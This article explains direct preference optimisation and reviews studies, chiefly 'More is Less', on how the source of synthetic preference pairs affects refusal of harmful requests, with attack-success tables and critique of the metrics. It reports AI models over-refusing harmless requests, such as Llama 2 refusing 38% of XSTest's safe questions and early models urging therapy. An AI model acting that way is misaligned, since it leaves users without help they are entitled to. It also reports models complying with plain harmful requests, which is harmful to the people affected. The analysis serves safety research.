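# Synthetic preference data from several models in safety training with direct preference optimisation: when and why more sources hurt

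## How preference pairs are made and how DPO learns from them

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on pairs of responses to the same prompt, one of them marked as better. Developers apply it late in training, to make a model more helpful or to stop it from assisting with harmful requests. Most of the responses in these pairs are synthetic, meaning that a language model wrote them, either the model in training or another, often larger, one. *More is Less* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared these sources and found that models trained on their own responses were safer. This is surprising at first, because a stronger model should write better refusals. The explanation depends on how DPO works and where the pairs come from.

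### From demonstrations to comparisons

The usual training pipeline has three stages (Cherednichenko and Klypa, 2026, *Suan*). Pre-training on a huge body of text teaches the model language and knowledge of the world. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer supplies prompts with finished responses and trains the model to make those responses more probable. Preference training comes last and uses comparisons between responses.

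People often find it easier to say which of two answers is better than to write a good one. Comparisons also help with safety because they can show a model what to avoid. Suppose a user writes, "Write a text message that gets my grandmother to send me her bank PIN." Supervised fine-tuning can make a refusal more probable, but it never presents the scam message as a bad answer. In a preference pair, the scam message is the rejected response, and the chosen response declines and perhaps suggests talking to the grandmother about money. Training then raises the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one. The chosen response can also explain what is wrong with the request, or answer a harmless part of it, instead of flatly refusing.

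### The DPO loss

Older methods of preference training first fit a separate reward model, a network that scores responses, to the comparisons. They then use reinforcement learning to train the language model to produce responses that score highly. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method that doesn't need a separate reward model.

They start from the same goal as the older methods: make the expected reward r(x, y) of a response y to a prompt x as high as possible, minus a penalty for drifting away from a frozen copy of the model, the reference model. The penalty is a constant β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far two probability distributions differ. This problem has a known exact solution. The ideal model gives each response its reference probability times exp(r(x, y)/β), divided by a constant Z(x) that makes the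 probabilities for that prompt sum to one. Solving the equation for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ) + β log Z(x)

where π is the ideal model and π₀ the reference model. Z(x) is a sum over every possible response, so computing it is hopeless in practice. A comparison, however, needs only the difference between two rewards. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a standard account of paired comparisons, a labeller prefers y⁺ to y⁻ with probability σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)). Z(x) is the same for both responses and cancels. Putting the model in training in the place of the ideal one leaves a loss that a computer can work out for each pair:

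L = −log σ( β log( π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x) ) − β log( π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x) ) )

Here x is the prompt, y⁺ the chosen response and y⁻ the rejected one. π(y|x) is the probability that the target model, the model being trained, assigns to response y after prompt x, and π₀(y|x) is the probability that the reference model assigns to it. The logistic function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) turns any number into a probability, and all logarithms are natural. Training lowers the average of L over all pairs.

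The implicit reward of a response is β log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ), which is β times the change in the response's log-probability due to training. The implicit reward margin is the chosen response's implicit reward minus the rejected one's. The loss is −log σ(margin).

At the first step of training, the target and reference models are identical, so both implicit rewards are 0 and the loss is log 2, about 0.693, for every pair. If training then raises the log-probability of the refusal to the grandmother request by 2 nats and lowers that of the scam message by 3, the refusal becomes e², or about 7.4, times as probable as it was, and the scam message about a twentieth as probable. (A nat is the unit of the natural logarithm.) With β at 0.1, the implicit rewards are 0.1 × 2 = 0.2 and 0.1 × (−3) = −0.3. The margin is 0.5, σ(0.5) is about 0.622, and the loss is about 0.474. Reducing the loss on this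 pair to 0.01 would take a margin of about 4.6, which at this β means a gap of 46 nats between the two changes in log-probability. Small changes per token can add up to a gap that large over a long text, because the log-probability of a response is a sum over all its tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes). A pair's effect on the model also weakens as its margin grows.

The loss can be the same even if training makes the refusal less probable, which is a much worse outcome. If the log-probability of the refusal had fallen by 1 nat and that of the scam message by 6, the margin would again be 0.5. Cherednichenko and Klypa observed a marked fall of this kind in the probability of the chosen responses when they trained Gemma-2 with DPO.

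The formula also has no term for harm. If the refusal differs from the scam message in another way too, such as length, layout or the habits of the model that wrote it, the target model can widen the margin by learning only that difference. The scope for this depends on where the two responses came from.

In Rafailov and colleagues' outline, both responses in a pair come from the reference model, which is the target model as it stood before DPO. In reinforcement learning, the "policy" is whatever produces the outputs, so responses sampled from the target model are called on-policy data and responses from anywhere else are off-policy. Even the target model's own responses become slightly off-policy during training, since the developer samples them once and the model then changes. Rafailov and colleagues expected that people would want to reuse public datasets. For cases where the model behind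 the data is unavailable, they recommended first fine-tuning the target model on the chosen responses, so that the reference model resembles the source of the data. Cherednichenko and Klypa find this unconvincing, because some of the theory assumes that the reference model and the source of the data are the same, and the fine-tuning does not make them so.

### Who writes and who labels

To make a preference pair, a person or model writes two responses and a labeller decides which is better. Wang and colleagues treat the choice of writer and the choice of labeller separately, which clears up much confusion. The labeller may be a crowdworker, a reward model, an LLM judge (a language model prompted to score or compare answers), or a simple rule such as "the larger model's answer wins". In a "human-labelled" dataset, people decided which response was better, but they may not have written the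 responses. In the datasets below, language models wrote them.

For the writing there are four practices, and the grandmother request can pass through each of them.

Suppose the target model is an 8-billion-parameter model that has just finished supervised fine-tuning. The developer has it answer the request eight times at a high sampling temperature, a setting that makes less probable words appear more often. Five drafts refuse and three comply. A reward model gives its highest score to one of the refusals and its lowest to one of the scam messages, and those two become the pair. This is self-generated data, so the two texts have similar vocabulary and style, though the refusal may well be shorter. If all eight drafts had refused, the pair would have set a better refusal against a worse one.

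In the second practice, OpenAI's GPT-4o writes a polite refusal to each prompt in the set, and the target model answers the same prompt once. The developer marks GPT-4o's response as chosen and the target model's as rejected. These are cross-source pairs, in which the chosen response always comes from one source and the rejected response always from another, so the source alone predicts the label. The method takes little work because nobody needs to read the responses, but it marks the target model's response as rejected even when that response is a perfectly good refusal. As an example of cross-source pairs, Wang and colleagues cite Intel's orca_dpo_pairs, in which GPT-4 wrote the chosen responses and a 13-billion-parameter LLaMA model wrote the rejected ones.

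Now let the target model, GPT-4o and four other models each answer the request once. A reward model scores the six answers and keeps the best and the worst. With such pooled candidates the two members of a pair still come from different models, but GPT-4o may supply the chosen response for one prompt and the rejected response for the next. Authorship then predicts the label only as far as some models really do score higher than others. (A reward model that picks freely between GPT-4o's answers and the target model's is also working from a pool, a small one, whatever the experiment calls it.)

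The last practice is dataset mixture, in which a developer combines finished datasets without changing their pairs. For example, the grandmother request is in a safety dataset with two responses from a single small model, and the developer combines that dataset with one about coding and general knowledge, whose responses came from other sources. Sources differ between pairs but may not differ within any pair. A claim that "mixing models hurts" could refer to any of the last three practices, and evidence about one is weak evidence about the others.

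### Where the common datasets come from

Three public datasets turn up again and again in this research.

The oldest dataset is HH-RLHF, which the AI company Anthropic described in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022). Crowdworkers held conversations with language models, mostly of 52 billion parameters, and at each turn saw two possible replies. In the helpfulness task they picked the more helpful one. In the harmlessness task they tried to provoke bad behaviour and picked the more *harmful* reply, and the conversation continued from there. The crowdworkers thus wrote the prompts and labelled the replies, while models wrote both replies in each pair, as *Constitutional AI* (2022), a later paper by the same group, confirms. Of about 44,000 harmlessness comparisons, 42,000 came from a single model, so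 this part of the dataset is close to single-source, though that source is not the target model for anyone training on the data today. The labels are also noisy, as Anthropic's researchers agreed with the crowdworkers only about 63% of the time. And because the workers were steering towards harm, the "better" reply in a harmlessness pair is often just the less bad of two. Bai and colleagues criticise their data for this reason, since past the first turn models could learn from it what to avoid but not what a thoughtful answer to a harmful request looks like.

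*PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2024) describes a Peking University dataset of 166,800 preference pairs over 44,600 prompts. Most of the prompts are synthetic. Alpaca3-70B, a 70-billion-parameter model, wrote 63.6% of them, and a model without safety training wrote another 14%. Three small models of the Alpaca family, which are Llama models fine-tuned on a public set of instructions, wrote the responses. For each prompt, the team sampled one response at default settings and ten more at a higher temperature, then removed garbled text and near-duplicates. Twenty-eight annotators, working with AI, labelled helpfulness and harmlessness separately, so one response in a pair can be preferred for helpfulness and the other for harmlessness. Wang and colleagues list Alpaca3-70B among the models that wrote responses, but according to *PKU-SafeRLHF* it wrote only prompts, so the responses came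 from fewer and more similar models than their description implies.

*UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) collected 63,967 instructions and had four models, drawn at random from a pool of 17, answer each one. The pool ranged from the 7-billion-parameter Alpaca to GPT-4. No people labelled the data; GPT-4 scored every answer, including its own, from 1 to 5 for instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. It did not score harmlessness, and researchers use the dataset mainly for general ability. This pooled design included models of several sizes from the same family so that the same writing style would appear in both good and bad answers. That was meant to keep a learner from mistaking style for quality, a safeguard that cross-source pairs lack by construction.

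### Attack success rate and over-refusal

To find out whether safety training worked, researchers send the model harmful requests and measure the share it answers harmfully. This share is the attack success rate (ASR), and lower is safer. It depends heavily on how responses are judged. Wang and colleagues use 100 requests from the AdvBench test set. GPT-4o rates each response from 1 to 5 for harmfulness, and only a 5 counts as a successful attack, so a response that gives partial help and earns a 4 counts as safe.

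An older and cheaper method searches for stock phrases. According to *SORRY-Bench* (2024), a response counts as a refusal if it contains wording such as "I'm sorry" or "As an AI", and as compliance otherwise. The two methods can give very different results. One of Wang and colleagues' Mistral models has an ASR of 0.89 by keywords and 0.03 by GPT-4o's ratings, because it rarely used the stock phrases but GPT-4o rated almost none of its responses as seriously harmful. The methods agree much more closely on polished commercial and open chat models. In *OR-Bench*, Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024) found that keyword and GPT-4 results differed by only 2.4% on one GPT-3.5 model and 1.2% on Llama 3 70B. Keyword figures are probably less reliable for small models in the middle of an experiment.

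A model that refuses every message has an ASR of zero, however ASR is counted, but it is useless. ASR does not measure over-refusal, which is declining a request that has a safe and sensible answer. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) contains 250 harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as where to buy a can of coke or how to kill a Python process, and 200 harmful ones as contrasts. That year's Llama 2 chat model, with its original system prompt, fully refused 38% of the harmless questions and partly refused another 21.6%. Mistral's 7B model fully refused only 0.8% of them, but it also complied with even the most unsafe requests. Ranking models by ASR alone or by over-refusal alone would have put one of these two near the top.

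Preference data can directly teach a model to refuse too much. Bai and colleagues point out that "I can't answer that" is probably enough to score very well on adversarial prompts, and that it is much easier to learn than being helpful. Some of their early models told users to seek therapy at any sign of displeasure. Across the 32 finished models that Cui and colleagues tested in *OR-Bench*, the rank correlation between rejecting harmful requests and rejecting harmless ones was 0.89. In *SSP-Bench* (2026), a newer suite of safety, security and privacy tests, it was 0.836. Given these correlations, a fall in ASR after training is quite likely to come with more refusals of harmless requests too.

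Over-refusal is also hard to measure. *SSP-Bench* finds no reliable relation between XSTest scores and its own measure of over-refusal. One likely reason is that XSTest is old, since Llama 3 70B already answered nearly all of its 250 harmless questions properly.

A model can also have a low ASR because its output is broken. When Cherednichenko and Klypa ran DPO on Llama 3.1 with β at 0.01, the quality of its responses collapsed. They judged its ASR uninformative about safety, since a model that can no longer write useful answers can't write useful harmful ones either. At ordinary settings, DPO cut ASR sharply across eight families of base models, but it also raised over-refusal and lowered the quality of answers. Wang and colleagues use ASR as their safety metric and add five tests of knowledge and reasoning. A badly damaged model would do poorly on those tests, but a model that had only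 become too quick to refuse could pass them all.

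## The controlled comparison of data sources for safety

In a study published at the second Conference on Language Modeling, Wang and colleagues tested how the source of preference data affects safety. They trained the same models on the same prompts with the same settings, and changed only how they built the preference pairs. Cross-source pairs gave by far the highest attack success rates. Self-generated data gave the lowest, but this finding is much less firm.

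### How the experiment worked

The six target models were Llama 2 7B, Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B in versions 0.1 and 0.3, Qwen2 7B and Qwen2.5 7B. All are small models from 2023 and 2024, and none had received its developer's chat training. Before DPO, Wang and colleagues ran supervised fine-tuning on each model for one pass over 100,000 examples, half from UltraFeedback for general ability and half from PKU-SafeRLHF for safety.

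For the DPO stage they took 10,000 prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF and built pairs for them in seven ways:

- Self-generated: a reward model picks the best and the worst of several responses from the target model.
- Pool of six: all six target models answer the prompt, and a reward model picks the best and the worst.
- Pool of eleven: the same six models answer, along with GPT-4o and four larger chat models (Llama 2 70B, Llama 3.1 70B, Mixtral 8x7B and a Qwen2.5 model of about 70 billion parameters). A reward model again picks the best and the worst.
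- Human-labelled: the original PKU-SafeRLHF pairs, unchanged.
- GPT-4o chosen: GPT-4o's response as chosen, the target model's own as rejected.
- Larger model chosen: a larger chat model takes GPT-4o's place.
- Human-chosen: the response that the annotators preferred in PKU-SafeRLHF takes GPT-4o's place.

The last three are cross-source pairs. "Human-chosen" is slightly misleading, since small Alpaca models wrote those responses and people only preferred them. No human wrote any response in the experiment, although Wang and colleagues conclude that models learn safety better from their own outputs than from examples by stronger models or humans. They also didn't test dataset mixture. "Multi-model" in their paper covers only cross-source pairs and pooled candidates.

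DPO ran for three passes over the 10,000 pairs, with β at 0.1, a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷ and a batch size of 8. If 8 is the total batch size across all processors, each model received 3,750 updates.

The test used the first 100 requests in AdvBench, and GPT-4o scored the model's response to each from 1 to 5. GPT-4o received Meta's list of prohibited uses, the request and the response. Before scoring, it was instructed to work out what the user wanted, how far the response provided it, and whether the request or the response contained prohibited content.

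### Attack success rates

The table shows the share of the 100 requests that got a response scored 5. The last row is a plain average over the six models.

| Target model | Self-generated | Pool of eleven | Human-labelled | Pool of six | GPT-4o chosen | Larger model chosen | Human-chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.39 | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.51 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.16 | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.64 |
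| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.31 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.52 | 0.62 | 0.56 |
| Qwen2 7B | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.29 | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| Mean | 0.14 | 0.22 | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.57 |

The results in the three cross-source columns are much worse than the rest. On every model, even the best cross-source result is worse than the self-generated one by at least 0.29. After both Qwen models were trained on pairs in which GPT-4o wrote every chosen response, GPT-4o gave the worst possible score to their answers to about two thirds of the harmful requests.

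The source of the chosen response in a cross-source pair also made little difference. GPT-4o surely writes better refusals than a 7-billion-parameter Alpaca model, yet the means are 0.54 and 0.57. On four of the six models, the three cross-source figures lie within 0.06 of one another. They should differ much more if the quality of the chosen response mattered most. All three cross-source settings use the target model's own response as the rejected one.

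The choice of target model matters about as much as the choice of data. Mistral 7B v0.1 trained with GPT-4o's responses as the chosen ones has an ASR of 0.30, and Qwen2.5 trained on self-generated data has an ASR of 0.29. A developer can't assume that another model would reach the 0.14 at the bottom of the table, but the ordering of the columns might carry over.

### More sources were not steadily worse

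The mean ASR was lower with eleven models in the pool (0.22) than with six (0.28), which doesn't fit the title *More is Less* if it suggests that safety falls as the number of sources rises. The larger pool gave a lower ASR on four of the six target models, and a much lower one on Mistral v0.3 (0.05 against 0.17) and Qwen2 (0.30 against 0.45). It did slightly worse on Llama 3.1 and Mistral v0.1.

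This comparison doesn't isolate the number of sources either, because the five additional models were much stronger than the original six and their developers had already trained them for safety. The reward model also had eleven responses to pick from instead of six, so its best pick would tend to be better and its worst pick worse. A fair test would add five models of the same size and quality as the first six, which Wang and colleagues didn't do. Still, the result is enough to reject a simple rule that each extra source makes the data more dangerous. Adding strong models to the pool probably helped, while always treating the response from one of those models as the winner coincided with the worst results in the table.

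The same caution applies when we compare the pools with self-generated data. The same reward model labelled all three datasets, but Wang and colleagues don't say how many responses the target model wrote per prompt in the self-generated condition. If it wrote twenty, the reward model chose from more responses than in either pool, and some of the advantage of self-generated data could come from the extra sampling.

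### Changing only the rejected response

The most informative comparison in the table is between the human-labelled and human-chosen columns. Both use the chosen responses from PKU-SafeRLHF. In the human-labelled data, the rejected response is the one the annotators liked less. In the human-chosen data, Wang and colleagues replaced that response with the target model's own.

The mean ASR rose from 0.26 to 0.57. ASR rose on all six models, by between 0.27 and 0.37, a narrow range given how much the models otherwise differ. On Mistral v0.1 it rose from 0.04 to 0.31, and on Llama 3.1 from 0.27 to 0.64.

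The chosen responses therefore can't explain the poor result, because the same responses did far better when paired with different rejected responses. Neither dataset is self-generated, so that can't explain the difference between them. The human-chosen data contain 10,000 of the target model's responses and the human-labelled data contain none, so the human-chosen pairs should have done better if all that mattered were how much of the data the target model had written.

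Replacing the rejected response changed both how similar the two responses were and whether anyone had compared them. Take the grandmother request from the first section. In the human-labelled data, two small Alpaca models, or the same one twice, answered it. The two responses look alike, and an annotator read both before deciding which was better. The human-chosen data pairs an Alpaca response with a rejected response from another model, such as Qwen2.5, so the two differ in wording and style as well as content. Nobody compared them, so if Qwen2.5 politely declined to write the scam message, its refusal was still used as the rejected response.

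Wang and colleagues favour the first explanation, that the target model learns superficial differences between the sources instead of learning about safety. They support this with loss curves and a linear classifier. The second explanation, that the automatic label is often wrong, would produce the same column of numbers.

An experiment could separate the two explanations by using a reward model to choose between GPT-4o's response and the target model's. The texts would still come from different sources, but the source alone would no longer determine the label. Wang and colleagues describe such variants in their setup, both for GPT-4o and for the larger models, but their full table of safety results has no row for either. Those rows would have been the most useful for telling the two explanations apart.

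Wang and colleagues don't state whether they used PKU-SafeRLHF's helpfulness or harmlessness labels. If they used the helpfulness labels, some chosen responses would be the more harmful of the pair, and the human-labelled column would understate how well human safety judgements work. The rise from 0.26 to 0.57 would remain, since the chosen responses are the same on both sides of that comparison.

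### How much of the ranking could be chance

The test used only 100 requests. On Qwen2, self-generated data gave an ASR of 0.27 and the pool of eleven gave 0.30, a difference of three responses. The standard error is the typical size of the error from testing one set of requests rather than another. For a share p of n requests it is √(p(1 − p)/n), which is 0.044 for 0.27 and 0.046 for 0.30. The standard error of the difference is √(0.044² + 0.046²), or about 0.064, which is more than twice the observed difference of 0.03. A 95% interval runs from a 0.095 advantage for the pool to a 0.155 advantage for self-generated data, so the Qwen2 result doesn't show which is safer.

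That calculation treats the two tests as independent, although both models faced the same 100 requests. Matching the answers request by request could make the comparison more precise, but even the most favourable overlap would not make the difference statistically significant. If all 27 requests that succeeded against the self-generated model also succeeded against the other model, the two would differ on only three requests, all in the same direction. If each difference were equally likely to go either way, all three would go the same way one time in four.

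Of the six gaps between self-generated data and the pool of eleven, only the two on the Llama models are larger than two standard errors (about 2.8 for Llama 2 and 2.4 for Llama 3.1). On both Mistral models the gap is two or three responses out of 100. All six gaps point the same way, which would happen by chance only one time in 32 if they were independent. This somewhat overstates the evidence, because the six models come from three families and faced the same requests. I think self-generated data probably has an advantage on this measure, but the size of that advantage is quite uncertain.

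The cross-source result is too large to be explained by sampling error. The smallest gap between a model's self-generated figure and any of its cross-source figures is 0.29, or about six standard errors, for Mistral v0.1.

None of these calculations account for variation between training runs. DPO on the same pairs in a different order can produce a somewhat different model. Wang and colleagues give one figure for each combination of model and data, with no spread over repeated runs, so we can't tell from their results how much an ASR would change if they retrained the model.

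### The keyword measure gives a different winner

Wang and colleagues also scored all the responses with a keyword search for stock refusals. On this measure, the pool of eleven beats self-generated data on five models and ties with it on the sixth. On Mistral v0.3, the keyword ASR is 0.12 for the pool and 0.68 for self-generated data. On Llama 2, it is 0.42 for the pool and 0.66 for self-generated data, which is slightly worse than even the 0.64 for pairs with GPT-4o's responses as chosen.

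Averages over the six models show how the ranking shifts:

| Data | ASR by GPT-4o's scores | Mean score from GPT-4o (1 to 5) | ASR by keywords |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-generated | 0.14 | 1.83 | 0.54 |
| Pool of eleven | 0.22 | 2.13 | 0.36 |
| Human-labelled | 0.26 | 2.35 | 0.74 |
| Pool of six | 0.28 | 2.32 | 0.63 |
| GPT-4o chosen | 0.54 | 3.48 | 0.77 |
| Larger model chosen | 0.55 | 3.49 | 0.85 |
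| Human-chosen | 0.57 | 3.56 | 0.86 |

The three kinds of cross-source pair come last on every measure. Self-generated data comes first only when GPT-4o does the scoring.

Keyword search can miss refusals that don't use stock phrases, and one of the paper's sample outputs probably illustrates this. The prompt asks for a script to exploit vulnerabilities in software. After training on the pool of eleven, Llama 2 begins its answer with "Sorry, but I can't complete this task". After training on self-generated data, it replies that the instruction "is not appropriate for this platform" and points the user to the terms of service. Both answers are refusals, but a search for "sorry" or "I can't" would find the first and could easily miss the second. GPT-4o and the big chat models use the stock phrases constantly, so a target model trained on their refusals will pick them up. A small model trained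 on its own drafts is less likely to. On this account, the keyword result mostly reflects vocabulary, and GPT-4o's scores are more trustworthy.

I think that is the most likely explanation, but GPT-4o's scores are still incomplete. On Mistral v0.3 with self-generated data, 68 of the 100 responses had no stock refusal phrase, and only 3 scored 5 for harm. At least 65 responses therefore had no such phrase and scored below 5. They could be refusals in unusual words, or vague, off-topic or garbled text that would get a low harm score and count as safe. The published figures don't show which, and one sample output isn't enough to tell. Keyword search can miss refusals, but it also counts a response as safe if the model apologises and then helps anyway.

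Low ASRs on the GPT-4o measure don't seem to come from turning full compliance into partial help, which would score 3 or 4 and so not count as a successful attack, since only a 5 does. The ASR and the mean score together imply that the responses that did not count as successful attacks scored about 1.3 on average, both for self-generated data and for the pool of eleven, so most of them must have scored 1. If GPT-4o was lenient towards writing that resembles its own, the effect was far too weak to stop the models trained on its responses from scoring terribly.

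Responses that score 5, which the paper calls "jailbroken", are less alarming than that word suggests. After separate training on the human-labelled data, the human-chosen pairs and the pairs with a larger model's responses as chosen, Llama 2 gave answers to the same exploit prompt that all scored 5, but none of the three contains any code. After training on the human-chosen pairs, for instance, the model wrote that the script should use buffer overflows, SQL injection and "other known attack vectors", and should end by producing a report of its findings, which restates the task more than it solves it. GPT-4o was instructed to judge intent and prohibited content, so a response can score 5 for going along with the request even if it gives the user nothing to work with. This is a reasonable measure for a study of safety training, because a more capable model with the same willingness might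 write the code. But an ASR of 0.66 here means that the model went along with two thirds of the requests, and the harm it could have done was probably much smaller than that figure suggests.

### Plain requests and missing baselines

A jailbreak usually means a trick to get past a model's safety training, such as a role-play story or a computer-optimised string of odd characters. Wang and colleagues call AdvBench their jailbreaking test set, but they describe no such tricks in their evaluation, and the request in their sample outputs is a bare instruction, so the 100 requests appear to be plain ones. The models with cross-source training therefore look worse than the word "jailbreak" implies, because they failed without anyone trying to fool them. The low ASR of the models with self-generated data is also no evidence that they would resist such tricks.

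The tables also have no score for the models after supervised fine-tuning and before DPO, so we can't tell whether cross-source pairs made the models more dangerous or merely failed to make them safer. "Hurts" can only mean "worse than the other data". For example, Qwen2.5's three cross-source figures are 0.66, 0.68 and 0.68. Maybe the model started at about 0.3 and DPO on these pairs undid its safety training. Or maybe it started at about 0.67 and DPO on these pairs hardly changed how it answered harmful requests, whichever model had written the chosen responses. I suspect the second, at least for the Qwen models, because the three figures are so close, but this is a guess. The difference matters to a developer because data that undo safety training are a hazard, while data that change little only waste money. Testing the six starting models on the same 100 requests would have answered the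 question with little extra work.

The comparison also doesn't measure over-refusal, so the model with the lowest ASR could be the most careful one or just the one that refuses most. Mistral v0.1 with self-generated data gave a fully harmful answer to one request in 100. That is an excellent result only if the model still answers harmless requests, such as how to kill a Python process. In other tests, refusal of harmful requests is closely correlated with refusal of harmless ones, so some of the safety advantage of self-generated data may well have come with more refusals of harmless requests.

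How likely this is depends partly on the reward model, which Wang and colleagues don't name. They say only that it is of high quality and determines which responses are superior for safety. A reward model that scores safety alone would tend to score the flattest refusal among a model's drafts highest. One that also scores helpfulness might give the highest score to a refusal that offers something useful. Training on these different choices would produce quite different models from the same drafts, yet both sets of choices would count as "self-generated data". Without the reward model's name, other researchers also can't exactly repeat the three best synthetic conditions, which all relied on a reward model for their labels.

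### The repeat on HH-RLHF

Wang and colleagues repeated the comparison with 10,000 prompts from the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF instead of the PKU-SafeRLHF prompts. They report the same pattern, with the safest models again coming from self-generated data and a reward model.

Crowdworkers wrote the prompts in HH-RLHF, so this repeat makes it less likely that the result depends on some quirk of PKU-SafeRLHF's mostly synthetic prompts. But the same team ran it and apparently changed only the source of the DPO data. Wang and colleagues describe it as support "across different evaluation benchmarks", but they mention no new test set, so the doubts about 100 plain requests, the missing starting scores and over-refusal apply here too.

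### General benchmarks hardly moved

In the body of *More is Less*, Wang and colleagues write that all the methods performed about equally well on general tasks, and their tables support this. According to the abstract, data from several models damages safety but improves performance on general tasks, an improvement the results don't show.

For this part they built pairs from 10,000 UltraFeedback prompts and tested the models on five benchmarks: ARC and MMLU (exam questions), HellaSwag and Winogrande (common sense), and TruthfulQA (questions that invite popular misconceptions). Qwen2.5 averaged 0.63 over the five with every kind of data, and Llama 3.1 averaged between 0.56 and 0.58. Averaged over all six models, UltraFeedback's original pairs gave the best score, less than 0.01 above the worst data source. As with safety, there are no scores from before DPO, so the tables can't show whether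 any of the data improved the models.

The averages hide some changes on individual benchmarks. On TruthfulQA, the pairs with GPT-4o's responses as chosen beat self-generated data on all six models, by 0.04 to 0.11. That is the best support in the tables for the claim in the abstract. On MMLU, the same pairs matched or trailed self-generated data on every model, mostly by 0.01, but by 0.06 on Mistral v0.3. Switching from UltraFeedback's original pairs to those with GPT-4o's responses as chosen lowered that model's MMLU score from 0.47 to 0.37 and raised its TruthfulQA score from 0.39 to 0.50, so its average barely changed.

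These scores come from different models than those in the safety tables. Wang and colleagues ran DPO on UltraFeedback prompts for the general benchmarks and on PKU-SafeRLHF prompts for the safety test. They report no general scores for the safety-trained models, so results on the five benchmarks don't rule out broken output as the cause of some of the low ASR figures.

It also weakens the claim that the damage from cross-source pairs is specific to safety. In the safety test, the models wrote free text and a judge read it. Researchers normally run these five benchmarks as multiple-choice tests, in which the model only has to give the right option a higher probability than the wrong ones. Cross-source pairs could have made the models' writing much worse, or much better, without changing these scores much. A fair comparison would also need a judge to read the models' free-text answers to ordinary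 requests.

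## Controlled comparisons on general abilities, where mixing often helps

Wang and colleagues found that the source of the preference pairs barely changed scores on knowledge and reasoning tests, which are normally multiple choice. Other groups have found that the source matters a good deal for models' written answers and their solutions to maths and coding problems. Mixing the target model's own responses with external ones often beats using either alone, provided that a judge picks the preferred response. Most of these studies didn't measure safety.

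### Mixing the target model's responses with external ones

He, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *AIR*, compared four mixing rates. Their target model was Tülu 3 8B SFT, a version of Llama 3.1 8B that has had supervised fine-tuning but no preference training. For each instruction they collected four responses from this model and four from other open models, and Llama 3.1 70B scored every response from 0 to 9. They then built pairs in four ways:

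- from the external responses only
- from one of the target model's responses and the four external ones, in any combination
- by pairing one of the target model's responses with each external one
- from the target model's responses only.

Every version had four pairs per instruction and the same distribution of score margins (the gap between the two scores in a pair). After one pass of DPO, pairing the target model's response with each external one gave the best average over six benchmark suites covering chat, instruction following, maths and coding. It beat purely external pairs by 1.38 points and purely self-generated pairs by 2.56. Purely external pairs beat self-generated ones by about 1.2 points, whereas self-generated pairs did better in the safety experiment.

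Matching the margins was a good precaution. In a separate test, He and colleagues found that pairs with a margin of 2 or 3 points beat pairs with a margin of 4 or more by 5.42 points on average, more than any difference between mixing rates. Wang and colleagues always took the best and worst responses available, so their self-generated and pooled pairs may have had quite different margins.

The benefit of self-generated data also depends on the task. In *SIMPLEMIX*, Li and Khashabi (2025) trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on UltraFeedback prompts, using either UltraFeedback's responses or the model's own. The same reward model labelled both sets. They tested the trained models on AlpacaEval 2.0, in which a judge compares a model's answers with GPT-4 Turbo's, with a correction for the advantage of long answers. Training on self-generated data gave scores 5.72 points higher on maths and 7.02 points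 higher on coding, but 2.85 points lower on creative writing and 3.29 points lower on personal recommendations. The benchmark has only 805 prompts across all categories, so each category is small and the two losses in particular could be noise.

Li and Khashabi then trained on a dataset mixture, made up of half of each kind of pair, with the total number of pairs kept the same. They did this for two target models and two sets of prompts, the second from the public preference dataset HelpSteer2. The table shows the win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0, in per cent.

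| Target model and prompts | Before DPO | External pairs | Self-generated pairs | Half of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B SFT, UltraFeedback | 8.52 | 14.23 | 15.17 | 20.64 |
| Tülu 3 8B SFT, HelpSteer2 | 8.52 | 14.74 | 15.26 | 21.11 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, UltraFeedback | 24.36 | 27.87 | 27.28 | 29.41 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, HelpSteer2 | 24.36 | 24.81 | 25.09 | 29.12 |

The mixture scored highest in all four comparisons, while self-generated and external pairs were within a point of each other in each. The abstract gives an average gain of 6.03 points over the two unmixed datasets, but this matches the average for the Tülu rows alone. The average gain over all four rows is about 4.5 points. The mixture also came first on eight other benchmarks, mostly of knowledge and common sense, but by only 0.4 to 1.1 points over the better unmixed dataset.

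External models probably help because they add good answers that the target model rarely writes. More varied text alone doesn't seem to explain the benefit. When Li and Khashabi made Llama's own responses more varied, the win rate fell from 26.94 at a sampling temperature of 1 to 26.18 at a temperature of 3, and to 21.41 when they prompted for a different answer each time. The reward model also rated these more varied responses much lower than the mixed data.

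### When one source always wins

The safety experiment left open whether cross-source pairs failed because the target model learned superficial differences between the sources or because many of the labels were wrong. He et al. tested this outside safety. At the mixing rate that worked best, a judge chose between the target model's response and an external one.

They then kept the half-and-half split of sources but fixed which source supplied the chosen response. In one dataset, high-scoring responses from the target model were always chosen over low-scoring external ones. In the other, high-scoring external responses were always chosen over low-scoring ones from the target model. This second arrangement is the same as that of the cross-source pairs in the safety experiment, except that a judge had scored the responses.

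Over three benchmarks, the model averaged 29.39 when the preferred response could come from either source, 23.37 when it was always the model's own, and 15.88 when it was always the external one. The model averaged about 16.9 before DPO, so training it to always prefer the external responses made it slightly worse. On ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult user requests, it scored 15.9 after that training, against 34.7 when either source could be preferred.

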